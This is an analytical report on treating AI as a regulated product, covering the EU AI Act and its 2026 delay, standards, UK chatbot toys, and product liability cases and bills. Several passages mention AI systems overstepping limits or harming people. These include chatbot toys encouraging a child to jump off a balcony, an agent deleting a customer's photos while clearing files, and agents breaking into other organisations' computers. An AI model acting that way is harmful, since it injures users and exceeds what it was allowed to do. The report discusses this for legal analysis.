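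A hospital that buys the tool is a deployer and has lighter duties than the provider. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool. A public hospital must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, but a supermarket chain with a similar tool would not. If the hospital puts its own name on the tool or substantially modifies it, it takes on the provider's duties, just as someone who modifies a toy and resells it takes on the manufacturer's.

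After the sale, the company must collect information on how the tool performs, and the Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for doing so. If the company learns that the tool has led to a breach of discrimination law, it normally has 15 days to report this as a serious incident. The market surveillance authority can demand the file, set a deadline of at most 15 working days for a correction, and order the tool off the market. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one.

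This would have forced Amazon to do what it did voluntarily, and would force less careful companies to do the same. But the Act doesn't specify how many good applicants the tool may wrongly reject, or how far its error rates for men and women may differ. The Ghent company therefore chooses its own pass marks, at least until standards supply them, whereas a toy tester works to exact forces and sizes.

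### Which systems need an outside assessor

Most providers of listed systems certify their own work. The table gives typical cases.

| System | Route into the high-risk class | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| CV-ranking tool | Listed use: employment | The provider |
| Exam-scoring software | Listed use: education | The provider |
| Credit-scoring software | Listed use: essential services | The provider |
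| Face recognition that picks people out of a crowd | Listed use: biometrics | A notified body, unless the provider has followed harmonised standards in full |
| AI that guides a surgical robot | Safety component of a medical device | A notified body, under medical device law |
| AI that stops lift doors closing on a passenger | Safety component of a lift | A notified body, under lift law |

Safety components follow the same assessment procedure as the product they belong to. Some product laws let manufacturers that follow harmonised standards skip assessment by a notified body, and manufacturers keep that option when they add high-risk AI to the product. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, makes this explicit.

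On this point the Act is more lenient than toy law. A toy maker without a harmonised standard to follow must go to a notified body, but a company with a new kind of CV-ranking tool may assess it alone, even if there is no agreed way to test it. According to the Act's preamble, professional certifiers had experience of product safety but not of risks like these, so it was better to limit their role at first. That was a fair description of the certifiers, but it was also a reason to doubt that companies would do much better on their own. Critics argue that self-certification fails the people whose rights are at stake.

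### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were due to apply to listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of a wider effort to simplify EU digital law. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), members adopted the amended text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The text came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

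The deadline for listed uses such as hiring is now 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in regulated products, it is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The delay is effectively longer for tools already on sale. If the Ghent company lawfully sells even one copy before the deadline, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk duties until it changes the design significantly. Software makers change their products often, so many will lose this exemption fairly soon, but it still gives a company a reason to release its tool by November 2027 and then avoid significant changes. Systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

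The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the high-risk regime. A factory robot, for example, might use AI to stop when a worker's hand comes too close. Its maker would have had to follow both the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation. Now it will follow the Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission must add AI requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. Lawmakers promised protection consistent with the AI Act, but that promise is hard to judge before the requirements exist. The Commission also gained the power to limit AI Act duties for other products whose own laws protect people equally well.

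The third change narrows the term "safety component". AI now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that detects a passenger in a lift doorway qualifies, but software that sends lifts to busy floors to cut waiting times doesn't qualify merely because it is in a lift. According to Orrick, a component still counts, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger someone's health or safety. The narrower definition seems a sensible reading of a risk-based law, though it gives more weight to the provider's description of its own product.

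### How far did missing standards cause the delay?

By the original deadline, no harmonised standard for the AI Act had legal effect. The European Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, according to its *General FAQ*. CEN and CENELEC announced the first to appear, EN 18286 on quality management, on 30 July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

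A provider that follows EN 18286 has a recognised way to show that it is well organised. That is useful, but it is a bit like having a standard for a toy factory's record-keeping and none for the toys themselves.

The standards were late for understandable reasons. In a newsletter, Smith lists complex work, scarce resources, a tight timetable and requirements that no existing international standard covered. The committee, set up in 2021, was among the largest and most diverse in European standard-setting, and it works by consensus. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that drafts that did well in public consultation could skip the usual formal vote. Comments from the consultation would then be held for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this change exceptional and temporary.

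Lawmakers gave the late standards as a main reason for the Omnibus, and the Commission's first proposal is good evidence that they meant it, because it made the start date depend on the standards being ready. The duties for listed uses would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that the means of compliance were available, according to *The EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* by the law firm Baker Botts.

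Late standards were not the only problem. The preamble to the Omnibus also cites member states' slowness in setting up their authorities, and it mentions rising costs. The Commission was late with its own guidelines, and it hadn't used its power to write substitute rules, known as common specifications, when the standards bodies fell behind. The law never forbade sales without standards, so the Ghent company could have certified its tool in August 2026 by working directly from the Act, though with more legal risk and probably higher bills. A face recognition company would have had more difficulty, because without standards it needs a notified body, and many countries had been slow to set up the system for appointing them.

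The missing standards probably account for most of the postponement in the Omnibus, but not for the machinery change or the narrower definition. Negotiators failed to reach an expected deal in April 2026 because they disagreed about the list of regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body that follows workplace safety standards, describes the machinery change as a late amendment that "long remained contentious". That argument was about overlapping laws and how much regulation manufacturers should face.

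Supporters of the delay see it as putting the steps in the right order. The law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* argued that the proposal changed the timing of the high-risk requirements, not their content. It would be odd to require companies to pass a test before it has been written, and a rushed assessment might add paperwork without improving safety much. Another firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), advises companies not to slow down, because the systems they need take a long time to build.

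Critics of the first proposal, including CADE in *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, complained that businesses would have no firm date to plan for. The final law sets fixed dates that apply even if the standards are late again, but it does not help an applicant whom a biased tool rejects in 2027.

Product law leaves the details to standards, and the committee needed five years to produce its first one. If AI changes faster than committees can agree on how to test it, the delay could recur with every new kind of system. But the first standards in a field are usually the hardest to produce. Toy testers have had decades to refine EN 71, and later AI standards can build on the first ones.

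Who writes the standards also matters, because a standard on fairness in hiring would settle questions that are partly political. Engineers from large companies have more time for committee meetings than campaigners do. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has looked into one about the committee's transparency and the range of experts on it. Consumers do have some say through ANEC, which represents them in European standard-setting. ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning and welcomed the result, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

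### Talking toys in Britain

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act, but some people there also support testing AI like other goods. Their calls grew louder in November 2026 because of chatbot toys. Mortimer (2026) reported in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* that a plush rabbit marketed for toddlers had given sexualised answers to questions. It was one of at least 28 chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing. Three weeks later, 52 MPs and peers called for such toys to be taken off the shelves until they were proved safe (Mortimer, 2026, *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*). One toy had repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony.

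Politicians understandably thought of product law here, because the rabbit has a manufacturer, shops sell it, and Britain already has toy safety rules, which derive from the EU's 2009 directive. But the familiar tests cover hazards such as loose parts, flammable fur and toxic dye. A rabbit could pass all of them and still be unfit for a toddler because of what comes out of its speaker.

The rabbit would also be an awkward case under the AI Act. Its chatbot is meant to entertain, so it has no safety function. A lawyer could argue that the chatbot is a safety component anyway, because a malfunction might endanger a child. Even then, the rabbit would be high-risk only if toy law also required an outside assessment. Otherwise it would have to meet toy law and general product safety law, but not the Act's high-risk duties.

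British ministers could use the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, which lets them make product safety rules without a new act each time. But the act defines a product as a tangible item, which probably covers a toy rabbit with a chatbot inside but not the same chatbot in a phone app.

Ministers would probably need a new law to cover a chatbot that isn't part of a physical product, and two parliamentary committees have called for legislation. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill covering the whole supply chain, enforced by a single regulator, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in British AI safety policy. One is that developers don't have to provide evidence of safety before they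 release a model. The government's AI Security Institute tests many of the most capable models, but only because companies let it.

The business committee doesn't think testing before release would be enough. It also proposes a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It wants regulation to become more flexible so that it can keep pace with the technology.

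## The case for holding AI makers liable for defective products

Checking AI systems before sale may prevent some injuries, and product liability compensates people for the injuries that still happen. Its supporters also expect that companies facing possible payouts will look for dangers an inspector would miss.

### What lawsuits can find out

The law professor Catherine Sharkey begins her argument with how little regulators know about a new technology. To write a good safety rule, an agency needs to know which dangers are serious and what it would cost to reduce them. If the rule is too strict, it keeps useful products off the market, but if the agency waits, people go unprotected. Liability lets the government put off writing a rule, because the company, which knows its product best, decides which precautions to take and pays damages if it decides badly.

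Lawsuits also bring out information, and Sharkey expects regulators to learn about AI from them, much as they do about medicines. The US government's voluntary risk framework already recommends that companies monitor their systems after release, and the threat of a lawsuit gives them a financial reason to do it. Testing a model before release wouldn't be enough, because American law can require sellers to warn customers about dangers they discover, or should have discovered, after the sale.

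Courts can also start handling AI harms before legislators agree on anything. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* argues that judges have handled many new technologies well since the mid-20th century and don't need a whole new body of law for AI. It concedes that the case law will take many years to develop, that some courts will get it wrong and that the 50 states may adopt different rules.

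Sharkey would combine liability lawsuits with checks before sale, as the United States does for drugs. She would rely more heavily on lawsuits until regulators know enough to write good rules.

The weak point in this argument is that most lawsuits end in a settlement, and regulators learn much less from a settlement than from a trial. Sharkey described the cases against social media companies over harm to young users as trial runs for AI. In June 2026, YouTube reached a confidential settlement a month before one of these cases was due to go to trial in Los Angeles (Patton, 2026, *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial*). Meta settled another plaintiff's claim during jury selection (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). Settlements do compensate the plaintiffs and probably worry other companies.

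### When is a chatbot's design defective?

Under the risk-utility test, a plaintiff would usually argue that the benefits of a safer design outweighed its cost.

Suppose a company runs a chatbot with 50 million users. It could add a safeguard that detects users in crisis and passes them to a trained person. The figures below are invented and cover one year.

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
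|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries | 15 | 5 |
| Cost of the injuries, at $1 million each | $15 million | $5 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | $0 | $2 million |
| Total cost | $15 million | $7 million |

The company would spend $2 million, or four cents a user, to avoid $10 million of harm. On these figures a jury should find the design without the safeguard defective. The test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, so it doesn't matter that the chatbot injures fewer than one user in three million.

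The answer can change once the jury counts what users lose. Suppose the safeguard also interrupts a million harmless conversations, such as those with nurses and novelists asking about overdoses, and each interruption deprives the user of help worth $10. The safeguard's total cost is then $12 million, more than the $10 million of harm it prevents, so leaving it out is no longer a defect. Much of the argument in a real trial would be over estimates like the $10.

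The test gives the company the right incentive only if enough injured people sue and win. If all ten avoidable injuries lead to successful claims, the company saves money by installing the safeguard. If only one does, paying the $1 million claim is cheaper than installing it. Many people harmed by a chatbot will never connect the harm to its design, so liability alone may lead companies to take too few precautions.

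It may also leave some victims without compensation. Five people are still injured after the company installs the safeguard, and they have no claim over the design unless they can identify a further improvement worth its cost.

Defects are harder to judge when an AI system keeps learning after it is sold. Brookings gives the example of software that reads MRI scans and, with experience, gets better at spotting some abnormalities but much worse at spotting others. A patient whose diagnosis was missed could argue that the designers should have prevented that trade-off. The jury would then have to judge both the engineers' original design and how it changed as the system learned.

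### Why it matters whether software is a product

American courts apply product liability to products, not services. Someone harmed by a service normally has to show that the provider was careless. Judges drew this line partly to protect doctors, architects and other professionals who sell their judgement to one client at a time.

Product liability law applies to products, and software is hard to classify as one or not. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a federal appeals court rejected product liability claims by people who fell seriously ill after using a guidebook to pick mushrooms. The judges held that the ideas in the book were not a product. They distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them almost like an instrument. An AI system has since misidentified a poisonous mushroom and put someone in hospital, and Sharkey asks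 whether its answer was more like the chart or the book.

She thinks courts should ask whether the reasons for strict liability, such as mass production and the maker's ability to spread the cost, apply to a thing, and stop asking whether it is tangible. A court in Ohio used this reasoning to hold that a one-off swimming pool was not a product. ChatGPT would count as a product, since everyone gets the same underlying system. An AI agent that a supplier trains on one law firm's files to write in that firm's style might be a service.

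Judges have disagreed about how to apply product liability law to social media. A California state court thought each user's experience was too individual for product law, even though the platforms ran on common algorithms. A federal court in California considered each feature separately, asking whether it was more like a physical object or an idea. Sharkey would prefer courts to ask who could have avoided the injury at the lowest cost. A Florida court came close to this approach when a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver sued over the company's app, which allegedly made drivers look away from the road. The court treated the app as a product largely because Lyft was best placed to control the risk.

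### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI let people have open-ended conversations with chatbots that played characters, most of them created by other users. In October 2024, Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company, its two founders and Google, alleging that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide as a result of long, intimate conversations with the chatbots.

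The companies asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for her claims about the ideas the characters expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the US Constitution. Conway also let Garcia pursue Google, on the theory that it had supplied a component.

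The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or caused Sewell's death. Other lawyers can cite the ruling, but a trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, credits the suit with setting off a wave of similar lawsuits.

### State lawsuits and new bills

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users. Suing over what a company told the public avoids some of the argument over whether software is a product.

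The AI LEAD Act would settle that argument nationwide. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings.

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 is stricter. Chatbot providers would have to ensure that using their chatbots doesn't injure users, and they could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). In the invented example, the five people injured despite the safeguard would have a much better chance of compensation. The bill covers customer service, general-purpose and companion chatbots, including those that businesses offer but didn't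 make. It would also limit what providers may do with chat logs.

Legislators introduced A5607 on 5 October 2026. A committee approved it two weeks later by five votes to one, with one abstention, and by 17 November it was waiting in the Assembly's appropriations committee. The full Assembly, the state Senate and the governor still had to consider it. A rival New Jersey bill, A5090, would fine companies $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain harmful conduct, but would excuse those that made reasonable efforts. Legislators choosing between the two bills have to decide whether a careful company should pay for accidents it couldn't prevent.

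### Europe's new liability directive

The EU has answered the product-or-service question by statute. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes software a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software.

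The directive replaces the 1985 law for products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. It originally said "after 9 December", but the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* brought the start forward by a day. Older products stay under the 1985 law, though older software may soon come under the directive, which treats a product as newly marketed if an update or an AI system's own continuous learning substantially modifies it.

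Suppose a man in Cologne with a peanut allergy buys an app that plans meals around allergies. The app recommends a sauce made with peanuts, and he spends a week in hospital. He can sue the app's maker. If the fault came from a language model inside the app, he can also sue the model's developer as the maker of a defective component. If either company is outside the EU, he can sue its importer or authorised representative. A company that had only put its own brand on the app would also count as a manufacturer. Any liable company may have to pay him the full amount, but it can then recover a share from the others. Contract terms cannot remove his right to claim.

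An injured person can claim medical bills and lost earnings, and damages for pain if German law allows them. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and the loss of data that is not used for work. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the directive removes the old €500 threshold for property damage.

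That list omits many of the harms that people associate with AI. Lost money, invasion of privacy and discrimination aren't grounds for a claim by themselves. If an AI agent makes a bad trade, its owner gets nothing under the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out this gap to companies that sell agents under their own brands. A nurse rejected by a biased CV-ranking tool would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law. Companies can't claim at all, because the directive protects only natural persons.

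### How the directive eases the burden of proof

The man in Cologne still has to prove his injury, the defect and the link between them. The directive helps him in several ways.

- If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose what it knows, in a form that he can understand.
- The court must presume that the app is defective if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, if the app breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it malfunctions in an obvious way.
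- Once he has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is of a kind that such defects typically cause.
- If the technology is so complex that proof would still be excessively difficult, he needs to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. He doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. It can also use the development risk defence, which excuses a maker if nobody could have discovered the defect given the most advanced knowledge available at the time. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, because developers often can't explain why a model fails. For software, though, the relevant period continues after sale for as long as the maker can still update the product, so the defence weakens once researchers have described a flaw.

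The presumption about safety rules links liability to checks before sale. A provider that skips a duty under the AI Act, such as keeping logs, may find it harder to defend itself in court. The EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest, so for the next year injured people will have fewer rule violations to cite.

### Which countries are late

A directive takes effect through national laws, and all 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to get theirs ready, but many will miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before that date, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, and seven, including France and Ireland, had taken only first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

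Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. Januschewsky reports that Austria's government had still not introduced a bill in parliament by 4 December. Northern Ireland, which follows some EU rules on goods, has to meet the same deadline, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

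Until its country passes the new law, an injured family may have to rely on older national law. The new laws will also differ between countries. The law firm Covington (2025), in a survey it updated in August 2026, found nine countries keeping the development risk defence, some with exceptions, while Finland's draft left it out. If no one could have discovered a defect in the allergy app, a customer in Helsinki could win a case that the man in Cologne would lose.

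### The AI Liability Directive and the attempt to revive it

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, including claims against organisations that use AI and claims over harms such as discrimination. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company had broken a duty of care, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach led to the system's harmful output. These rules would have made the rejected nurse's case easier to prove. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

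The argument came back after AI agents got into other organisations' computers in 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules in a European Parliament debate on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which nobody would call innovative. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and needs less regulation.

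Regulators can fine a company under the AI Act, but the Act doesn't make the company compensate anyone. The new product liability directive already covers a phone charger that causes a fire, and it would cover an AI system that caused one in the same way. A new law would matter most for harms the directive doesn't cover, such as financial losses, discrimination and damage to businesses.

Van Sparrentak also wants liability to cover testing and development. A maker can avoid liability under the product liability directive by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, so the directive may not cover harm from a model that is still being tested. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, says recent incidents with agents have made the question of liability during testing more pressing. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested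 a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

### Who is responsible when an AI system acts by itself?

Critics of the product model argue that autonomous behaviour makes it harder to tell who is responsible for harm. Unlike a toy train, an AI agent chooses its own steps, and its developer may not have predicted any of them. Suppose a small business asks an agent to clear out old files, and the agent deletes a customer's family photographs from a shared folder. One company trained the model, another built the agent, and the business wrote a vague instruction.

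Brookings rejects the defence that "it's the algorithm's fault". Companies advertise a system's ability to learn and charge for it, so they should bear the losses when it learns something harmful. They should also bear losses caused by bad data, unless someone has deliberately sabotaged the system, because a developer should expect the kinds of data its customers are likely to supply. Under the EU directive, too, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The owner of the photographs could claim in full from either the agent's maker or, if the model was defective, the model's developer, and leave them to divide the cost.

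This addresses who pays, but the owner still has to show a defect. An agent that handles a million tasks well and one badly may be safer than a human assistant, just as a driverless car can crash and still drive better than most people. If courts treated every bad outcome as a defect, developers would be insuring their customers against all accidents, but if courts required plaintiffs to find the faulty part of a neural network, most claims would be hopeless. The EU's presumptions are a compromise between the two, and no one will know how well they work until judges have applied them.

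### Can a developer foresee every misuse?

The law doesn't require developers to anticipate everything that people will do with a general-purpose system, which developers also say they can't do. A driver who crashes at twice the speed limit can't blame the carmaker, and Brookings would apply the same principle to people who use AI in clearly inappropriate ways. The EU directive covers only foreseeable use, including reasonable mistakes and the predictable behaviour of children. A court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was at fault, for instance by ignoring a safety update.

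It is harder to hold a maker liable when someone else misuses its product. Sharkey compares AI developers to the turbine maker in the asbestos case. The maker of an image generator, for example, might have to add safeguards once it learns that people are retraining the tool to produce sexual images of children. In Europe, a third party's crime doesn't reduce the maker's liability if a defect in the product contributed to the damage.

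In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by contrast, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed protecting developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse if they accept certification by government-approved private bodies. That would give companies more certainty and might persuade them to accept closer supervision. But it would also remove some of the pressure to keep looking for dangers the certifier hadn't thought of, and Sharkey sees that pressure as the main benefit of liability.

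### Are a chatbot's answers protected speech?

Most harm from chatbots comes through words, and the US Constitution limits the government's power to punish speech, including by awarding damages in private lawsuits. If publishers had to pay whenever a reader acted on a bad idea, they would print much less. Developers say the same reasoning protects chatbots and the people who want to hear from them.

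In Garcia's case, Judge Conway separated the product's design from the words it produced. This works well for claims about missing features, such as age checks or a way to report dangerous conversations, because a court can assess them without judging any particular sentence. It works less well when the complaint is that the model encouraged someone's delusion, because the proposed safer design would be one that produced different words. American courts have not yet settled how to treat such claims.

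Europe has a similar problem. The directive covers software but not information, so an e-book with a dangerous recipe falls outside it. The maker of the allergy app might argue that its peanut sauce recipe was also just information. The man's lawyer would answer that the app was supposed to check ingredients against his allergies and failed to. That seems the better argument, but it would be weaker if he had asked a general-purpose chatbot for dinner ideas.

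### What if the damage exceeds the company's assets?

A company can't pay out more than it owns. Character.AI, which investors valued at over $1 billion in 2023, entered bankruptcy proceedings in October 2026 and began looking for a buyer. It blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, so lawsuits were probably only part of the cause. Anyone with an unpaid claim against it now has to compete with its other creditors.

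The problem is much worse for a catastrophe, because it weakens the incentive beforehand as well as the compensation afterwards. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage:

expected harm = 1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

expected payment = 1/1,000 × $50 billion = $50 million

A precaution that removed the danger for $100 million would be a bargain for society, but a loss for a company that counted only the savings in liability. These numbers are invented, but the same gap between society's interest and the company's appears whenever the possible damage is much greater than the company's worth.

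The law professor Gabriel Weil suggested a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a system's failure causes a smaller injury but could have caused a disaster, courts would add punitive damages to reflect that larger risk, so the company would pay for it while it still had the money. This only works if a smaller accident happens first and a court can estimate how close it came to disaster. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance.

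The EU directive lets governments set up compensation funds for people injured by companies that have gone bankrupt, preferably without using taxpayers' money. A fund could help victims after an ordinary insolvency, but it would have to be enormous to cover a trillion-dollar disaster. It also wouldn't make companies more careful unless they paid into it according to the risks they took.

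## The objection that rights and society-wide effects cannot be checked product by product

Checks before sale and lawsuits after an injury both deal with one product at a time. Rights lawyers argue that this works for a loose wheel but not for discrimination or an unfair decision. Other critics worry about harms that build up from many products, none of which looks dangerous by itself.

### Lifts and benefits offices

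Kaminski and Selbst object that the EU AI Act treats AI systems like lifts or toys, although many high-risk systems do the work of a bureaucracy. An engineer can judge a lift without knowing much about the building's owner. When a program scores benefit claims to help officials decide them, the fairness of those decisions also depends on the officials' instructions, how closely they check the scores and whether a claimant can appeal.

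In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. A program that helped them choose whom to investigate treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials also made families repay large sums over small paperwork mistakes, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Ződi argues in *The EU AI Act* that the Act's checks could have prevented this, but only because everyone now knows what to look for. He mostly blames unfair procedures, the misuse of sensitive data and breaches of the rules on automated decisions. A more accurate program might have sent officials to different families, but those families would have faced the same harsh demands.

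The choice of product law also affects who enforces the Act. A Finnish draft law of October 2024 assigned enforcement to ten existing market surveillance authorities, and an Italian bill chose the national cybersecurity agency. Luxembourg and Malta chose their data protection authorities, which have more experience with rights. Kaminski and Selbst expect enforcement to vary widely between countries as a result. An inspector who has spent a career on radio equipment may be very good at spotting a missing test record but not know how a court would define indirect discrimination.

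The same problem affects the standards. Toy makers have used harmonised standards and the CE mark for decades, but Gornet and Maxwell point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024) that nobody had used them to certify respect for fundamental rights before the AI Act. Until detailed standards exist, each developer has to turn broad legal principles into software. Almada and Radu worry in *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024) that a developer who misreads the law will build the mistake into a large system that is slow to change.

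These private standards are subject to some public control. In 2024, in a case that began with a request for toy safety standards, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the requested harmonised standards were part of EU law and that the public had a right to see them. The Commission can also reject a poor standard and write its own specifications. But campaigners still have no vote on what goes into a standard on fairness, even if they can read it.

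### Accepting some harm, or asking whether someone's rights were violated

*The EU AI Act* (Almada and Petit, 2025) traces the difficulty to structural differences between two traditions of EU law, product safety and fundamental rights. The differences are easiest to see when a harm is rare. Suppose a lift door bruises one passenger in every 50 million journeys. If the maker has followed the standards and no reasonable design would do better, the authorities will probably leave the lift in service. But if a hospital refuses to hire a nurse because she is pregnant, it can't defend itself by showing that it treated the other 9,999 applicants properly.

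Kaminski and Selbst likewise argue that relying on recalls means accepting that some people will be hurt before anyone acts. In EU rights cases, judges usually ask whether someone violated a right, not whether the damage passed a certain level.

Ződi adds that an engineer can list most of a toy's dangers before anyone plays with it, but the meaning of a right such as privacy or free speech emerges later, as judges hear particular cases. Product rules also depend on numbers, and Ződi calls the AI Act the first EU product law with almost no clear numerical criteria. He doesn't conclude that governments should give up on checks before sale, which he thinks suit physical dangers well, but he expects people to discover most of AI's effects on rights by trial and error.

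The usual formula for risk, probability times severity, also causes problems. Almada and Radu argue that it misses the parts of a right that nobody can express as a number, and harms that accumulate from practices that each do little damage. For example, a shop that records what one customer buys may hardly affect her privacy. But if her bank, employer, gym and 30 apps keep similar records, someone who combines them could work out her health, religion and debts.

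Almada and Petit organise their argument around three well-known problems in technology law:

- The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than the rules.
- The "regulatory lens" is the category through which lawmakers see a technology. Someone who thinks of a hiring program as a product will look for defects in the program and may overlook the manager who follows its rankings blindly.
- Path dependence is the tendency of institutions to keep working as they always have. An agency that has always checked technical files is likely to go on checking technical files.

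Almada and Petit warned in an earlier version of the article that the mixture might provide too little product safety and too little protection of rights.

The contrast between the two traditions can be exaggerated, because most rights aren't absolute. Under European equality law, an employer may use a neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage if the rule serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. If the job demands it, a fire service can require applicants to carry a heavy hose, even if fewer women pass. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) goes further and argues that, in practice, EU technology law already uses rights to manage risks and balance interests. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) connects the two traditions through the idea of harm, since an assessor can ask how likely a system is to harm someone's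 rights and how badly.

British safety law may offer a way to decide when a remaining risk is acceptable. It requires companies to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they must keep adding precautions until the burden of the next one would far outweigh its benefit. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes applying this rule to the Act. For example, the rule would require a developer to halve a hiring tool's gap in error rates between groups if that took only a week's work.

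But the tool could pass this test and still discriminate unlawfully against a particular applicant. In a rights case, the employer also has to justify its decision before a judge to the person it affected. A developer, by contrast, decides for itself what risk is acceptable, averaged over everyone who might apply. An assessment can therefore reduce violations but can't establish that none has occurred.

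### The "policy baggage" of risk regulation

Kaminski uses the term "policy baggage" for the habits that lawmakers bring from environmental and safety law when they describe the harms of AI as risks. She thinks risk regulation may still fit AI well enough in many ways, but she advises noticing its blind spots and correcting for them.

Regulators tend to assume that people will use the technology. Kaminski calls this approach "techno-correctionist", a term from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin, who has written about programs that predict whether an offender will commit another crime. Regulators can ask the developer to make those predictions more accurate or less biased, but they are less likely to ask whether a judge should sentence one person based on statistics about other people. The AI Act is a partial exception because it bans nine practices, but Kaminski and Selbst consider the bans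 narrow and trace almost all of the original ones to news stories about particular systems.

Risk regulation also favours harms that officials can count. Kaminski cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to consider terrorist attacks because it said the risk could not be quantified. With AI, it is fairly easy to count stolen identities but much harder to count losses of dignity or autonomy. Relying on averages can also leave some people less protected. When American officials decided how much of a danger was acceptable, they typically based the decision on an average adult white man, even though other people might be more vulnerable.

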